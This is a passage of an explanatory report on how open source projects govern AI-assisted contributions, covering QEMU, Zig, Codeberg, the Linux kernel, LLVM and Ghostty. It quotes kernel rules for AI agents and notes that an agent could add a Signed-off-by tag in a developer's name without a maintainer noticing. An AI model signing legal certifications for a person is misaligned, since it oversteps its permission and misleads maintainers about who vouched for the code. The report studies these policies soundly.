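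QEMU's developers had expected to loosen the rule eventually. The June 2025 patch that introduced it, QEMU's *docs*, treated a strict ban as a safe place to start. A proposal that September, QEMU's *docs/code-provenance*, would have exempted mechanical changes with little creative content. The project agreed to consider exceptions case by case, but Bonzini warned in *docs/code-provenance* that they "do not 'solve the AI copyright problem'". An exception would only record that the project found a contributor's reasoning acceptable. The ban was still in place when Open Source Says No checked it on 12 October 2026.

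The copyright argument is strongest for large pieces of core code, which are hard to trace and replace, and much weaker for a ten-line fix that follows almost automatically from the surrounding code. A total ban covers both, which makes the rule simpler but is hard to justify by legal risk alone.

### Quality and reviewers' time

Górny accepted that AI could help a careful developer but did not trust every contributor to be careful. According to Willison, Servo's maintainers complained that contributors submitted plausible-looking code they did not understand and often had not tested. Górny and the Servo maintainers were describing earlier models. Bonzini argues that a ban was easy to maintain when AI output was rarely usable on its own, but is harder to justify now that the tools have improved.

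A ban can also keep out good code. Willison (2026) describes how the developers of Bun, a JavaScript runtime written in Zig and owned by the AI company Anthropic, made Bun compile four times faster by changing their own copy of the Zig compiler. Because of Zig's ban, they did not plan to offer the change to the project. A Zig developer later explained that the project would have turned the code down even without the ban.

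Better models have not reduced the work of reviewing, though. Bennée reports that bug reports to QEMU began to rise sharply around March 2026, apparently because models had become much better at finding security faults. One account filed 120 seemingly valid reports within minutes. AI-written reports often include a command line and a test that reproduces the fault, which developers had been asking people to supply for years.

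The reports can also be very long. One ran to nearly 4,000 words and came with its own testing program. Bennée read it for some time before working out that QEMU would shut down if somebody tampered with the data it received while moving a virtual machine. A specialist would still have to determine whether this mattered. Nearly half of the confidential reports still open concern parts of QEMU with few or no active maintainers, and probably nobody will act on them.

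QEMU has started using language models to sort incoming reports and send them to the right developer. This does not conflict with its ban, which concerns patches. But the reports suggest that a project worried about reviewers' time has to limit the volume of submissions as well as keep out poor ones. Bennée asks people to look for faults in the parts of QEMU they use, cut speculation from their reports and propose a fix, since a patch is often quicker to read than the explanation.

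### Objections to the AI industry

Górny accused AI companies of disregarding copyright and the people affected by their products, and blamed the AI boom for wasted energy, layoffs and spam. According to Creative Commons' *Avoiding generative AI development tools* (2025), the organisation's technology team would be reluctant to use AI coding tools even if they helped, because developing and deploying them causes harm.

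A ban at one project probably has no noticeable effect on the industry. Its supporters need not expect one, since people refuse to take part in things they consider wrong even when they can't stop them. A public refusal may also influence other developers. Petridis (2026) argues in *The GNOME LLM Policy That I Want* that such policies are meant to shape social norms. Górny similarly wanted Gentoo to be able to advertise itself as "made by real people".

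Armin Ronacher, the creator of the web framework Flask, takes the opposite view of the politics. *Codeberg Divides* (Ronacher, 2026) argues that open source developers can use language models to take power back from large corporations. The argument has some merit, since a small team with AI can attempt work that once needed a company, but the team may then depend on a different company for its tools.

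### Review as an investment in people

Zig's case for banning AI-generated code does not depend on copyright or ethical objections. Loris Cro, who works for the foundation behind Zig, explains it in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (2026). Maintainers could often make a change themselves with less effort than it takes to coach a newcomer through it. They coach newcomers anyway because some stay for years and become much more productive. Reviewing a first pull request is therefore a bet on the contributor, and the quality of that request matters less than what the contributor may do later.

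In symbols, let *v* be the value of a newcomer's first pull request, *c* the cost of reviewing it, *q* the chance that the newcomer becomes a regular contributor and *V* the value of their later work. Reviewing pays off if

*v* + *qV* > *c*.

AI may raise *v* by improving the code, but Cro worries about *q*. Regular contributors need to know the code well, think through their changes and help when something breaks later. Reviewers can learn little from model-written code about whether the person who sent it can do any of this. Because Zig receives more pull requests than it can review, the ban makes sense even if AI users are a decent bet, as long as the other people waiting are a better one.

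Cro supports this with experience. Contributors who stayed wrote much of Zig's cryptography code and added its ability to build Windows resource files. Most AI-assisted submissions were poor. Some did not compile, and some first-time contributors sent 10,000 lines. Cro does not say how many newcomers stay or whether AI users leave sooner, so *q* remains a guess. A newcomer who uses AI to understand unfamiliar code might become useful faster.

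The argument is also weaker for a project with few volunteers, which gives up more by turning people away. It supports a rule for newcomers better than a rule for everyone, because it does not explain why Zig should restrict developers who are already trusted. It also does not explain why Zig should refuse a good fix from someone who never intends to return. QEMU's developers have similar hopes for newcomers, though. Some who send a single patch stay and take on larger jobs, which, Bennée writes, is how the project tries to sustain its developer community.

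### Enforcing a ban without proof

QEMU declines a contribution if AI use is "known or suspected". Suspicion would be a poor reason to suspend someone's account, but maintainers don't owe contributors a merge, and a contributor can try again. A wrong guess still does harm, because it may put off a newcomer who spent a weekend on the patch, and there is no neutral party to appeal to.

Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley, is confident that he can recognise AI users. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that people and language models make different kinds of mistakes and that heavy users of coding agents have "a certain digital smell". Kelley admits that Zig probably has not caught everyone. Maintainers never learn about the cases they missed, so their experience will tend to make them overconfident. In the Stack Overflow users' experiment, people confidently recognised only about half of the AI-written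 posts. Code may be easier or harder to judge, but Kelley offers no measurement.

Unlike a detector, maintainers can ask contributors questions. Cro describes pull requests that looked fine, from contributors who denied using AI until their replies to reviewers revealed that they had used it. The discussion also tests whether the contributor understands the change, which matters more to Zig than who typed it. But it takes up reviewers' time, which the ban was meant to save.

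Other projects avoid long discussions about suspected AI contributions. AI Contribution Policies' *Human Responsible* (2026), a template that projects can copy, lets maintainers close anything they believe is AI-generated without a detailed explanation. It includes an apology to anyone they misjudge and does not restrict what contributors do on their own machines. One small PHP library bans people who submit largely AI-generated pull requests. Zig expected fewer violations of its AI rules after moving from GitHub to the hosting site Codeberg, partly because GitHub had been encouraging users to write bug reports with its Copilot assistant.

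Critics can fairly reply that a ban penalises honest people. The project will refuse a patch from a contributor who admits that AI wrote one test, but may merge the same patch from someone who says nothing. The people most likely to comply are also those most likely to have used AI carefully. A ban also gives contributors a reason to hide their use of AI, which the project would want to know about. If a court later decided that a certain model's output infringed copyright, QEMU would have no record of which patches to remove. Bonzini's "AI-used-for" line would at least help identify them.

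Cro thinks the complaint that nobody can detect AI use misses the point, because Zig wants to find good long-term contributors and does not need to catch every violation to do so. That is a reasonable defence of Zig's rule, since anyone who keeps contributing will have to show in later discussions that they understand their work. It is a much weaker defence of a ban based on copyright, because a single copied passage can cause trouble however well the contributor understands it. Disclosure rules also depend on honesty, but they give contributors less reason to lie than bans do.

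### Codeberg's ban on hosting

Codeberg, a competitor to GitHub, is run by a German non-profit association. In July 2026 the association's members voted 358 to 144, with 14 abstentions, to stop hosting "vibe-coded" projects, which people make mainly by telling an AI what they want. About half of the active members took part, according to Codeberg. The terms quoted by OMG! Ubuntu (2026) now exclude projects that "mostly consist of code written by" generative AI. Projects can still accept some AI-written code.

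Codeberg, which hosts other people's projects, bans those mostly written by generative AI. It cites unresolved copyright questions, according to Linuxiac's *Codeberg Git Hosting Platform Bans Projects Mostly Written by Generative AI*. It also has a financial reason. OMG! Ubuntu reports that vibe-coded projects are using up its storage and the computers that run automated tests, while storage drives that cost it about €700 a few years ago now cost €3,700. Codeberg does not review the code it hosts, so it cannot argue that it is protecting reviewers or training contributors.

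The financial argument only partly supports the rule. Higher drive prices make every project more expensive to host, and a human-written project costs as much to store as an AI-generated one of the same size. Ronacher suggests that Codeberg should write rules against spam or heavy resource use if those are the problem. Codeberg could reply that AI lets people create far more projects than before, but a storage quota would deal with that without anyone having to determine whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

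Ronacher also thinks the word "mostly" makes the rule vague and hard to enforce, and could not say what percentage of their own recent projects AI had written. A developer might design a program, have a model draft it and then rewrite half the lines. Moderators will have to decide whether AI mostly wrote the result, because the terms do not settle it. Ronacher expects moderate users to leave and would have preferred a clearer ban. SourceHut (2026), another hosting service, announced in August that it would change its terms after asking its users whether to limit or prohibit AI.

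### Projects that changed their rules

Projects have moved both toward and away from bans. RedMonk found that by spring 2026 bans had spread beyond low-level system software to desktop programs such as the image editor GIMP and to games software. In September 2026 a study recorded that the search engine Meilisearch required contributors to disclose AI use. By 11 November, Open Source Says No was quoting a Meilisearch rule that bans AI-generated content in "external contributions", including comments and descriptions. The rule does not specify what Meilisearch's own team may use.

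Projects that restrict AI-generated contributions aren't necessarily hostile to AI. Meilisearch advertises AI-powered search, and awesome-claude-skills is a list of add-ons for Anthropic's Claude. The maintainers of awesome-claude-skills stopped accepting pull requests openly made with AI because they were receiving too many.

Bigger projects have also considered bans. *Add QEP428* (nyalldawson, 2026) proposed a strict ban for QGIS, a widely used mapping program. In 2026 Debian's developers proposed, in *General Resolution*, forbidding AI assistance in "direct contributions" such as packaging, documentation and translations. Like Gentoo's rule, the proposal dealt separately with upstream software.

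NetBox, a tool for keeping records of computer networks, removed its ban on AI-generated contributions and wrote guidance for AI agents. By April 2025, Servo's steering committee had voted to relax its ban, according to SegmentFault's summary of Azabani's post. The post called the vote a mistake and urged the committee to reaffirm the ban. Servo still refused AI-generated contributions in October 2026.

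Libreboot gave up its total ban on AI-generated code in November 2026. The project makes free software that starts a computer before the operating system loads. It builds on another project, coreboot, which accepts AI-generated code, so Libreboot was already distributing such code, as Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026) explains. Removing it all would have meant maintaining separate versions of other people's software, which Libreboot did not have the resources to do.

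Libreboot's founder remains strongly critical of AI, and the new policy aims to reduce AI-generated code where practical. A feature for controlling laptop batteries had caused wireless faults, and the project recently dropped it after an AI-generated fix resolved them. But the project plans to include new coreboot code that would replace Intel's proprietary start-up software on some older laptops, provided the code is good enough. The founder suspects AI helped write that code, but considers removing the proprietary software more important.

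## The Linux kernel: human sign-off and disclosure of AI help

The Linux kernel's maintainers, unlike QEMU's, let contributors sign the Developer Certificate of Origin for AI-assisted code. Whoever submits the code must review it and sign for it. From February 2026, the kernel's rules also called for contributors to add a line disclosing AI help. In October, when only about one in ten patches carried the line, the maintainers agreed to drop it.

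Kernel contributors email their changes, called patches, to a public mailing list and to the maintainers of the affected part of the kernel, known as a subsystem. The message explaining a patch ends with a few standard lines called tags, such as Signed-off-by. If a maintainer accepts the patch, the message and its tags become part of the kernel's permanent history. A series of patches usually starts with a cover letter, an email that introduces the series but does not enter that history.

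### From proposal to rule

In July 2025 Sasha Levin, a kernel developer at Nvidia, proposed guidelines for AI coding assistants and shared configuration files for them, as Zack Brown (2026) recounts in *Kernel News*. Levin first disclosed AI help with a Co-developed-by tag. Kernel developers use that tag for a second human author, who must also sign off on the patch, which a model cannot do. Others suggested Assisted-by, which mentions the tool without making it an author.

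Dave Hansen, another kernel developer, drafted a broader document on content that contributors generate with any tool. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say over what goes into it, also wanted a broad rule. In November 2025 he wrote that it should "literally just talk about tooling", according to Brown (2027), in *Zack's Kernel News*. He conceded that AI could make the results "much more subtle", but did not think this was a new kind of problem.

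The Maintainers Summit, a yearly invitation-only meeting of about 30 kernel developers, discussed the question in Tokyo later that year. The participants agreed that a human must take responsibility for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose the tools they used. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that Levin offered to document these rules but did not commit to enforcing them. Torvalds doubted that the kernel needed a special tag and thought a mention in the patch's message would be enough.

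Levin's *README: add AI Coding Assistants section*, posted that December, put the rules in the kernel's README, the first file a newcomer opens. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the documentation, worried that text for machines would eventually crowd out text for people. Levin then moved the rules to a separate file and left a notice in the README, beginning with "CRITICAL", that tells any AI assistant to read them. Corbet said he would apply the patch "if nobody screams", and nobody did. Torvalds merged it for Linux 7.0 on 10 February 2026, according to the file's *History log*.

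In January, while developers were still discussing the documentation, the kernel developer Lorenzo Stoakes had pushed for wording aimed at AI slop. Torvalds replied that documentation would never stop it, because people who send slop do not label their patches. He merged the tag a month later, although the same objection applied to it.

### What the document requires

*AI Coding Assistants*, in the Linux kernel documentation, first requires all code to be compatible with "GPL-2.0-only", the kernel's own licence. This is version 2 of the GNU General Public License, without the option of using a later version. Files must also carry the standard identifier that names their licence. Contributors already had to do both. The document doesn't explain the hard part, which is finding out whether a model has reproduced code under some other licence.

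The next rule is that AI agents "MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags", because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. This is the project's own interpretation, and no court has ruled on it. The rule is also hard to enforce because Git, the program that stores the kernel's history, can add the tag automatically, using the name of whoever set it up. An agent on a developer's computer could therefore sign in the developer's name, and a maintainer reading the patch could not tell.

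The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licensing rules, add the sign-off, and take "full responsibility for the contribution". The document sets no penalty for someone who signs without reading the code. In practice, a careless contributor risks losing the maintainers' trust, which matters much more to someone who sends patches every week than to someone who sends only one.

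The last part of the original document, which the maintainers have since removed, asked for the Assisted-by tag. Contributors had to name the AI tool and the model version, followed by any specialised analysis programs, but not everyday tools such as text editors. A patch under discussion in March 2026, *scripts/checkpatch: add Assisted-by: tag validation*, had these tags (without the email addresses):

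```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-opus-4.6
Co-developed-by: Alex Hung
Signed-off-by: Alex Hung
Signed-off-by: Harry Wentland
```

The patch has sign-offs from two people and none from the model. It was meant to make checkpatch, the kernel's script for catching mistakes in patches, recognise the new tag. Bart Van Assche (2026) pointed out on the mailing list that, a month after Torvalds merged the rule, checkpatch still gave a warning when contributors followed it and used the tag.

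The two pages that mentioned the tag also differed in tone. Levin's document said contributions "should" include it. The kernel's general guide to submitting patches said contributors needed to add it and that leaving it out "may impede the acceptance of your work". Neither page mentioned any other consequence.

### The argument over free advertising

The dispute that ended in the tag's removal began when Jori Koolstra followed the documented rule and added a model's name to some clean-up patches. On 1 July 2026 Christian Brauner, a kernel maintainer, complained that the project's history had become "a bit like a free advertising platform" for AI companies. In *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, Brauner (2026) proposed replacing the names with "Assisted-by: LLM". He would have preferred to require no disclosure, since most people outside the core group ignored the rule.

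The next day Jeff Layton posted a patch to do that. Laurent Pinchart's reply (2026) quotes Layton's reasons: compliance was patchy, the tag advertised proprietary products, and nobody had made clear why the kernel was collecting the information. Stoakes agreed about the advertising but defended the tag. He argued that people can take offence if a reviewer asks whether they used AI, and that a tag lets the reviewer raise the subject without accusing anyone. He thought it useful even if only some contributors added it. It also left a record, though incomplete, that might help developers trace faulty patches and compare bug rates with and without AI.

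Theodore Ts'o, whom Mauro Carvalho Chehab (2026) quotes, objected to naming models for a more practical reason. Some developers use unreleased products whose names are still secret. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, did not mind what the tag said as long as it stayed. In reply to Layton's patch, Kroah-Hartman (2026) noted that some people like to show off which model they use, while some companies forbid it. He told contributors who objected to the advertising to make up a name.

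On 22 July Corbet (2026) reposted Brauner's simpler format but hesitated to apply it. He did not think it was his role to set policy and wanted to see a consensus first, so he asked the Technical Advisory Board, the group of kernel developers that the document had come from. He also noted that at least one maintainer was removing Assisted-by tags from patches before applying them, which "would seem to undermine the whole policy", and asked whether the new format would be enough to stop this.

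By September the simpler format was in the document. The top line of the trailer above would have become:

```
Assisted-by: LLM
```

The complaint about advertising was reasonable but fairly minor. Companies' names already appear throughout the kernel's history, and several developers who approved Brauner's patch put their employer's name after their own. But an employer has paid for the work, while an AI company gets mentioned because somebody used its product. The names in the tag might also have helped developers trace patches from a model that later proved faulty, but only if contributors reported them accurately. Kroah-Hartman, the tag's main defender, relied on the names so little that he suggested inventing one.

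Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested a more informative version of the tag, "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]", which tells reviewers what the AI did. Without that detail, a patch gets the same tag whether a model translated its message or designed the whole change. Corbet's patch did not include Ryabitsev's version. Brauner had also proposed dropping the general rule and letting each subsystem ask for the information its maintainers wanted.

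### A procedure for finding bugs

Between late July and September, the maintainers added a procedure for using AI to find and fix bugs. According to the document, they added it because maintainers waste too much time on "unverified reports and untested fixes".

The assistant must first read all the relevant documentation, not just search it for keywords, and note which version of the code it is examining. For any nontrivial bug, it must try to write a reproducer, a small test that triggers the bug. If the bug then appears not to be real, the assistant must stop. Otherwise it must write a fix, build the kernel with it, and check the fix by running the reproducer or repeating the whole analysis. If the fix doesn't work, the assistant must discard it and try another.

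The assistant then prepares a message explaining the problem, identifies the right maintainers and states plainly anything it could not build, test or reproduce. It also uses the kernel's threat model, which describes the attacks the kernel should withstand, to decide whether the fault is a security vulnerability or an ordinary bug. The human reporter reviews the result, and the assistant "must never send anything itself".

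Reporters must include a fix because, according to the document, an assistant that can find a bug can nearly always fix it. QEMU's Bennée likewise asks reporters to propose a fix, but the kernel's rule also recommends writing it in the same session that found the bug, while the model's reasoning is still in its context. That probably produces better fixes, but a single misunderstanding can then lead to a report, test and fix that are consistent with each other and all wrong.

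This procedure is more useful to a reviewer than the tag was, because a maintainer can run a reproducer without trusting whoever sent it, whereas an Assisted-by line depends entirely on the contributor's honesty. But the procedure works only if the assistant reads and follows it. Many contributors had evidently never seen the rule about the tag, and their assistants had not found it for them, despite the notice in the README.

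### Who used the tag, and how

The maintainers who favored the tag wanted it to guide reviews, not to gather statistics. Kroah-Hartman used it to decide how to review a patch, and Pinchart used the same information to decide how to review it and how soon. Kroah-Hartman had been using AI himself to help search the kernel for faults, and when he submitted fixes for what it found, he told reviewers to check everything independently.

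Kroah-Hartman planned to ask for the tag if a contributor appeared to be hiding AI use, and said "if they lie, well, that's on them". But few maintainers asked, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). Some contributors did not know about the rule, and others left the tag out partly because they feared a backlash. Contributors had another reason to leave it out if a tag meant closer review or a longer wait.

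The news site LWN counted the tags during the development of Linux 7.3 and found them on 1,884 of 18,533 patches, or 10.2%, up to the seventh test version. This is a poor measure of how much contributors used AI, because it leaves out those who did not disclose their use and those whose maintainer deleted the tag. Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed at the 2026 Maintainers Summit that about 90% of contributors now used language models. His estimate is of people, so someone who uses AI for one patch in twenty counts the same as someone who uses it for all of them.

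The missing tags made it hard to draw any conclusion from a patch without one. Let *a* be the share of all patches that had AI help. If nobody added the tag falsely, the share of untagged patches that had AI help is

(*a* − 0.102) / (1 − 0.102).

Nobody knows *a*, but most plausible values give a discouraging result. If AI helped with 30% of all patches, it helped with 22% of the untagged ones. If it helped with half of all patches, it helped with 44% of the untagged ones, and contributors disclosed only about a fifth of their AI use. It would have been a serious mistake for a reviewer to check a patch less carefully because it had no tag.

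The tag was no better for measuring AI's effect on the kernel. In September Torvalds blamed AI, mostly as a joke, for an unusually large early test version of Linux 7.3. Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, wrote that the kernel already had a tag that could show whether he was right. The tag could have given only a minimum count of AI-assisted patches. Stoakes's comparison of bug rates would have had a worse problem, because people who disclose AI use may be more careful than people who don't, and the untagged patches would include many that AI had written. If the tagged patches had fewer bugs, the reason might be the care taken by people who follow the rules more than any effect of AI.

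### The removal of the tag

At the 2026 Maintainers Summit in Prague on 8 October, Corbet said the project should either enforce the requirement or drop it. Brauner called the tag pointless. Torvalds thought many people were ashamed to admit using AI, and worried that a compulsory tag might discourage them from using the tools at all. Shuah Khan still found the tag useful, but the meeting agreed to get rid of it. Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly proposed a "Not-assisted-by" tag instead, and Arnd Bergmann said such a tag would help him decide whom to spend time helping. Zig's developers have much the same worry about coaching newcomers who use AI, and responded with a ban.

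Levin, who had written the rule, posted the patch to remove it the next day. Kroah-Hartman had changed his mind and supported the removal, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). By early November the section on attribution had gone from the kernel documentation. The March patch would now need only the human lines:

```
Co-developed-by: Alex Hung
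Signed-off-by: Alex Hung
Signed-off-by: Harry Wentland
```

Kernel maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, although some headlines announced that developers no longer had to disclose AI use. Summit attendees suggested putting this information in the cover letter. Levin's patch also did not change Hansen's document on generated content, which "still clearly requests" disclosure, as a developer had pointed out in a July reply to Layton. Pinchart had been asking for something similar for months. He thought reviewers needed the information when a patch arrived and had only a slight preference about whether it went into the permanent history.

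The change therefore keeps most of what Kroah-Hartman and Pinchart wanted the tag for, if people write honest cover letters. But it loses the searchable record that Stoakes had hoped would help with faulty patches. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a hostile blog post, makes this objection more sharply, arguing that when serious defects appear, nobody will easily be able to tell whether AI introduced them. Developers can still look up old cover letters in the mailing list archives, but this takes a lot of work. The record was not much of a loss, since it covered only a tenth of patches, but the maintainers never found out how many a properly enforced tag would have covered, because hardly anyone tried to enforce it.

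LPAR also warns that hiding AI-written code could make the kernel's licence unenforceable in the United States, where copyright protects only what people wrote. The tag would not have prevented this, since it did not identify which lines came from a model.

AI has begun to review patches as well as write them. A bot called Sashiko comments on submissions, and in August the developer Jakub Kicinski announced funding to use Meta's models for these reviews. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports that several models examine each patch to filter out problems that one of them has made up. This kind of review does not depend on knowing who or what wrote the code, and a maintainer still has to decide what to do about the comments.

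### Torvalds and the comparison with compilers

After the Summit, Pinchart argued on the mailing list that the kernel still needed clear expectations about AI, even if some people ignored them. Torvalds replied on 13 October that Pinchart should then give up compilers and write everything in assembly language by hand. He wrote, in the message that Linuxiac quotes, that the kernel would not adopt "stupid rules" against particular tools. He expected contributors to understand what they were doing, whatever tools they used.

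The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a compiler translates a program that somebody has already written, and its output is reliable enough that developers seldom read it. A language model may write the program itself from a request that leaves most decisions open, so somebody has to read the result closely. Torvalds would presumably agree, since he asks for understanding. But a maintainer can't tell from a patch whether its author understands it, and knowing that AI wrote most of it is a good reason to ask. Asking contributors to disclose a tool is also different from banning it, and the tag had never stopped anyone from using AI.

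Torvalds's argument about the limits of written rules is stronger. The people who worried Stoakes in January were the least likely to add a tag, and the 7.3 figures suggest that many conscientious contributors did not add one either. A requirement to understand the code at least applies to everybody, and a reviewer can test a contributor's understanding by asking questions, as Zig's maintainers do.

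Reviewers need time to question contributors, and Torvalds's answer is to admit fewer newcomers. He told the Summit that the kernel should make it harder for them to contribute and put less effort into teaching them, according to the LWN report that LPAR quotes. He said he ends each of his own AI sessions with a couple of hours of clean-up, more than a free account allows. When Corbet asked whether this might shut out talented new developers, Torvalds answered that the project wanted only serious ones, and that being serious included having enough resources. LPAR objects that kernel work will come to require an employer who pays for AI. The rules don't require contributors to use AI, but newcomers without good tools may find it harder to meet the standards of maintainers who have them.

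That same week Torvalds posted ten AI-assisted patches of his own, meant to stop processors from slowing each other down when many read the same file. He said that Anthropic's Claude Code had written the code, the tests and the first draft of the documentation, and had reviewed the code under his direction. He ran the speed tests himself and measured a 23-fold improvement in an artificial benchmark, but warned that no real workload would gain as much. Reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that appears only when operations overlap in a particular way, and raised concerns about how the code frees memory. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) relays a report that Torvalds has handed the work to Kiryl Shutsemau, who had worked on the problem before.

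Experienced developers make mistakes like these without AI, so one series of patches is no evidence that the model did worse than Torvalds would have done alone. It does show that an expert's understanding does not replace review by other people. Torvalds also told those reviewers how he had made the patches.

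## LLVM and Ghostty: contributors must understand their work

Linus Torvalds expects people who send patches to the Linux kernel to understand them, but the kernel's documentation only requires them to review AI-generated code and take responsibility for it. The compiler project LLVM and the terminal program Ghostty have written rules that require contributors who use AI to understand their work. LLVM relies on reviewers to check this, mostly by asking contributors questions. Ghostty also controls who may submit code.

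### How LLVM arrived at its rule

LLVM is a toolkit for building compilers, which turn source code into something a computer can run. Its policy already let people use AI, but during 2025 its developers saw a growing number of "nuisance contributions" made with language models, according to *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, the January 2026 change that introduced the new rule.

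Reid Kleckner drafted several versions of the rule. The first set a general quality standard for all contributions, and a later one focused on getting newcomers to start with small changes. But people can misunderstand even a ten-line patch. In the forum thread *LLVM AI tool policy*, Kleckner shifted the emphasis to understanding, so that contributors would never have to tell a reviewer "I don't know, an LLM did it".

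Some developers wanted a stricter rule. In the earlier *LLVM AI tool policy* thread, one called for a blanket ban because AI had already used up scarce review time and nobody could tell whether its output raised licensing problems. In the later thread, another pointed out that LLVM had long discouraged bulk automated changes, even those made with a simple text-replacement script, unless the community approved them first. This developer thought an overly permissive policy "betrays the duty of care we have to our users". That concern is serious for a compiler because a fault in it can end up in every program built with it.

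One participant objected that the rule would exclude people who cannot program but want to contribute AI-assisted changes. The exclusion is deliberate, because someone who can't read a patch can't check it, and a reviewer would have to do all the checking. The LLVM Project Council found "broad community support" for the proposal and accepted it.

### What LLVM requires

LLVM's *AI Tool Use Policy* allows contributors to use any tool, provided there is a "human in the loop". They must read and review everything a model has written before asking anyone else to, and be able to answer questions about it. They are the authors and are fully accountable for the work. They should also be confident that it is good enough to justify a reviewer's time. The policy covers code, design proposals, bug reports and comments on other people's pull requests.

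LLVM requires contributors to label work that contains "substantial amounts" of AI-generated content, for instance with the Assisted-by line that the kernel later dropped. The labels are meant to help reviewers, not to track which parts of the code AI wrote. LLVM does not define "substantial". In an earlier debate, *Our AI policy vs code of conduct and vs reality*, one developer argued against requiring disclosure of every use, because reading a search engine's AI summary might then count.

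The policy also bans autonomous agents, including GitHub's @claude agent, from acting in LLVM's online spaces without human approval. Review bots may not post comments that no person has checked, but developers can opt in to a review tool if a person remains involved.

LLVM is stricter about tasks labelled "good first issue", which it sets aside for people learning the code. Nobody may use AI to fix them. The tasks are rarely urgent, so LLVM loses little by leaving them for a learner. LLVM objects that "fully automating" the fix would waste the chance to learn, but the rule is worded more broadly and appears to forbid a newcomer from getting AI help with even one line. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026), a study of 209 projects' AI policies, found six that reserve beginner tasks in this way, including Firefox.

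### Extractive contributions

LLVM calls a contribution "extractive" if the work of reviewing and merging it outweighs the benefit to the project. The term comes from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public*, which gives the example of a pull request too complex to be worth reviewing. Kleckner liked the word partly because it is a dry, technical label for a nuisance.

Taken literally, the definition would rule out many first contributions by people who have never used AI, because working with newcomers usually takes more work at first than their contributions are worth, as one LLVM developer acknowledged. But LLVM welcomes newcomers for the same reason Zig's developers coach them, so a reviewer presumably also has to consider the contributor's possible future work. Deciding whether a pull request is extractive then partly means judging the person who sent it.

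A maintainer who thinks a contribution breaks the rule is supposed to paste in a standard reply saying that the pull request does not appear to comply with the policy and needs "additional justification" before anyone reviews it. The contributor can then make the change smaller, simpler or more useful. If the discussion isn't making progress, maintainers add an "extractive" label so that other reviewers can give the pull request lower priority. If the contributor still doesn't improve it, maintainers ask moderators to lock the conversation.

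Kleckner's draft was harsher. Maintainers would have called the pull request extractive outright in their standard reply, and were then to "refrain from further engagement". The final version gives a wrongly suspected contributor a better chance to respond, and the maintainer does not have to prove that AI wrote anything. LLVM concedes that nobody can weigh a contribution's burdens and benefits objectively, and leaves the decision to reviewers. But a contributor can paste the standard reply into a chatbot and send back a fluent justification, which somebody then has to read.

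Other projects have borrowed from LLVM. The *AI Usage Policy* of webpack, a tool that packages JavaScript code for websites, copies the main rule and the explanation of extractive contributions almost word for word. It leaves out the agent ban and the reserved tasks. It only encourages disclosure, but if a contributor does not mention heavy use of AI, maintainers may doubt that a person has checked the work. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has a variant that requires a human to write the comments.

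### A dispute over a bot

LLVM's developers were arguing about an exception to the policy while it was still a draft. In *AI-assisted Bazel Fixer Bot*, Google engineers proposed a bot to repair the files for Bazel, one of several systems for building LLVM from source code. LLVM does not require contributors to keep the Bazel build working, but Google depends on it, and its engineers were fixing it by hand several times a day.

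The bot would watch for build failures and first run a conventional tool that adds missing dependencies. If that didn't help, an AI agent would examine the change that broke the build and suggest a fix. The bot would test each suggestion by running the build, and give up after repeated failures. If the build worked, the bot would open a pull request for a person to review and merge. In a trial on six weeks of past failures, AI fixed about 85% of them, and most of its fixes were identical to the ones engineers had written.

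Critics wanted a person to check each fix before submitting it, as the draft policy required. The engineers replied that this would add a step but no extra scrutiny, because they would be reviewing the pull requests themselves. A few people at Google had done more than 85% of the reviews on the last 500 Bazel pull requests. Another developer in the thread thought it more honest for the bot to open the pull request, since the project's records would then be accurate. Some critics also feared that the model would reproduce code under incompatible licences. That seems unlikely for most of these fixes, which add a line or two of boilerplate specific to LLVM.

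The LLVM Project Council approved the bot because a human would review its work and the reviewers accepted responsibility for it. The council added that the decision was "not a precedent". The bot breaks the main rule, since nobody reads its output before it asks for a review. But LLVM adopted the rule to stop contributors from leaving other people to check their work, and these reviewers had asked for the bot. Kleckner had written in January, in a comment on *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*, that the policy would need exceptions. The policy now lists this one, and LLVM will consider any others individually.

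### Ghostty's three sets of rules

Ghostty is a terminal emulator, a program for typing commands to a computer. Its creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, and many of its other maintainers use AI regularly. They tightened the rules for outside contributors in three steps over about six months.

Ghostty's first step was a disclosure rule, which codenote's *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop* dates to 19 August 2025. Hashimoto wanted the rule to help him decide how much attention to give each pull request. In SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source*, he recalls getting perhaps one bad pull request every six months before AI, and one every other week afterwards. That would be a thirteenfold increase, though the figures are his impression.

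Disclosure did not reduce the number of bad submissions. On 22 January 2026 Hashimoto merged *Updated AI usage policy for contributions* (mitchellh, 2026), which let outsiders use AI only for accepted issues, meaning tasks the maintainers had already agreed to. Maintainers would immediately close other AI-generated pull requests and ban anyone who submitted bad AI content. Hashimoto offered to keep helping junior developers who put AI aside and made an effort. The *AI Usage Policy* of Delve, a debugger for the Go language, adapts Ghostty's policy and includes the rule on accepted issues.

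Limiting AI to accepted issues spares maintainers from reviewing features nobody wanted, but it does not test whether contributors understand their code. When a user suggested that contributors also name the model, Hashimoto answered that it mattered more to know that they had used AI at all. Hashimoto hopes eventually to require full transcripts of AI sessions, matched to the resulting code. Transcripts would show much more clearly than a label whether a contributor had questioned the model's work, but reviewers would need time to read them.

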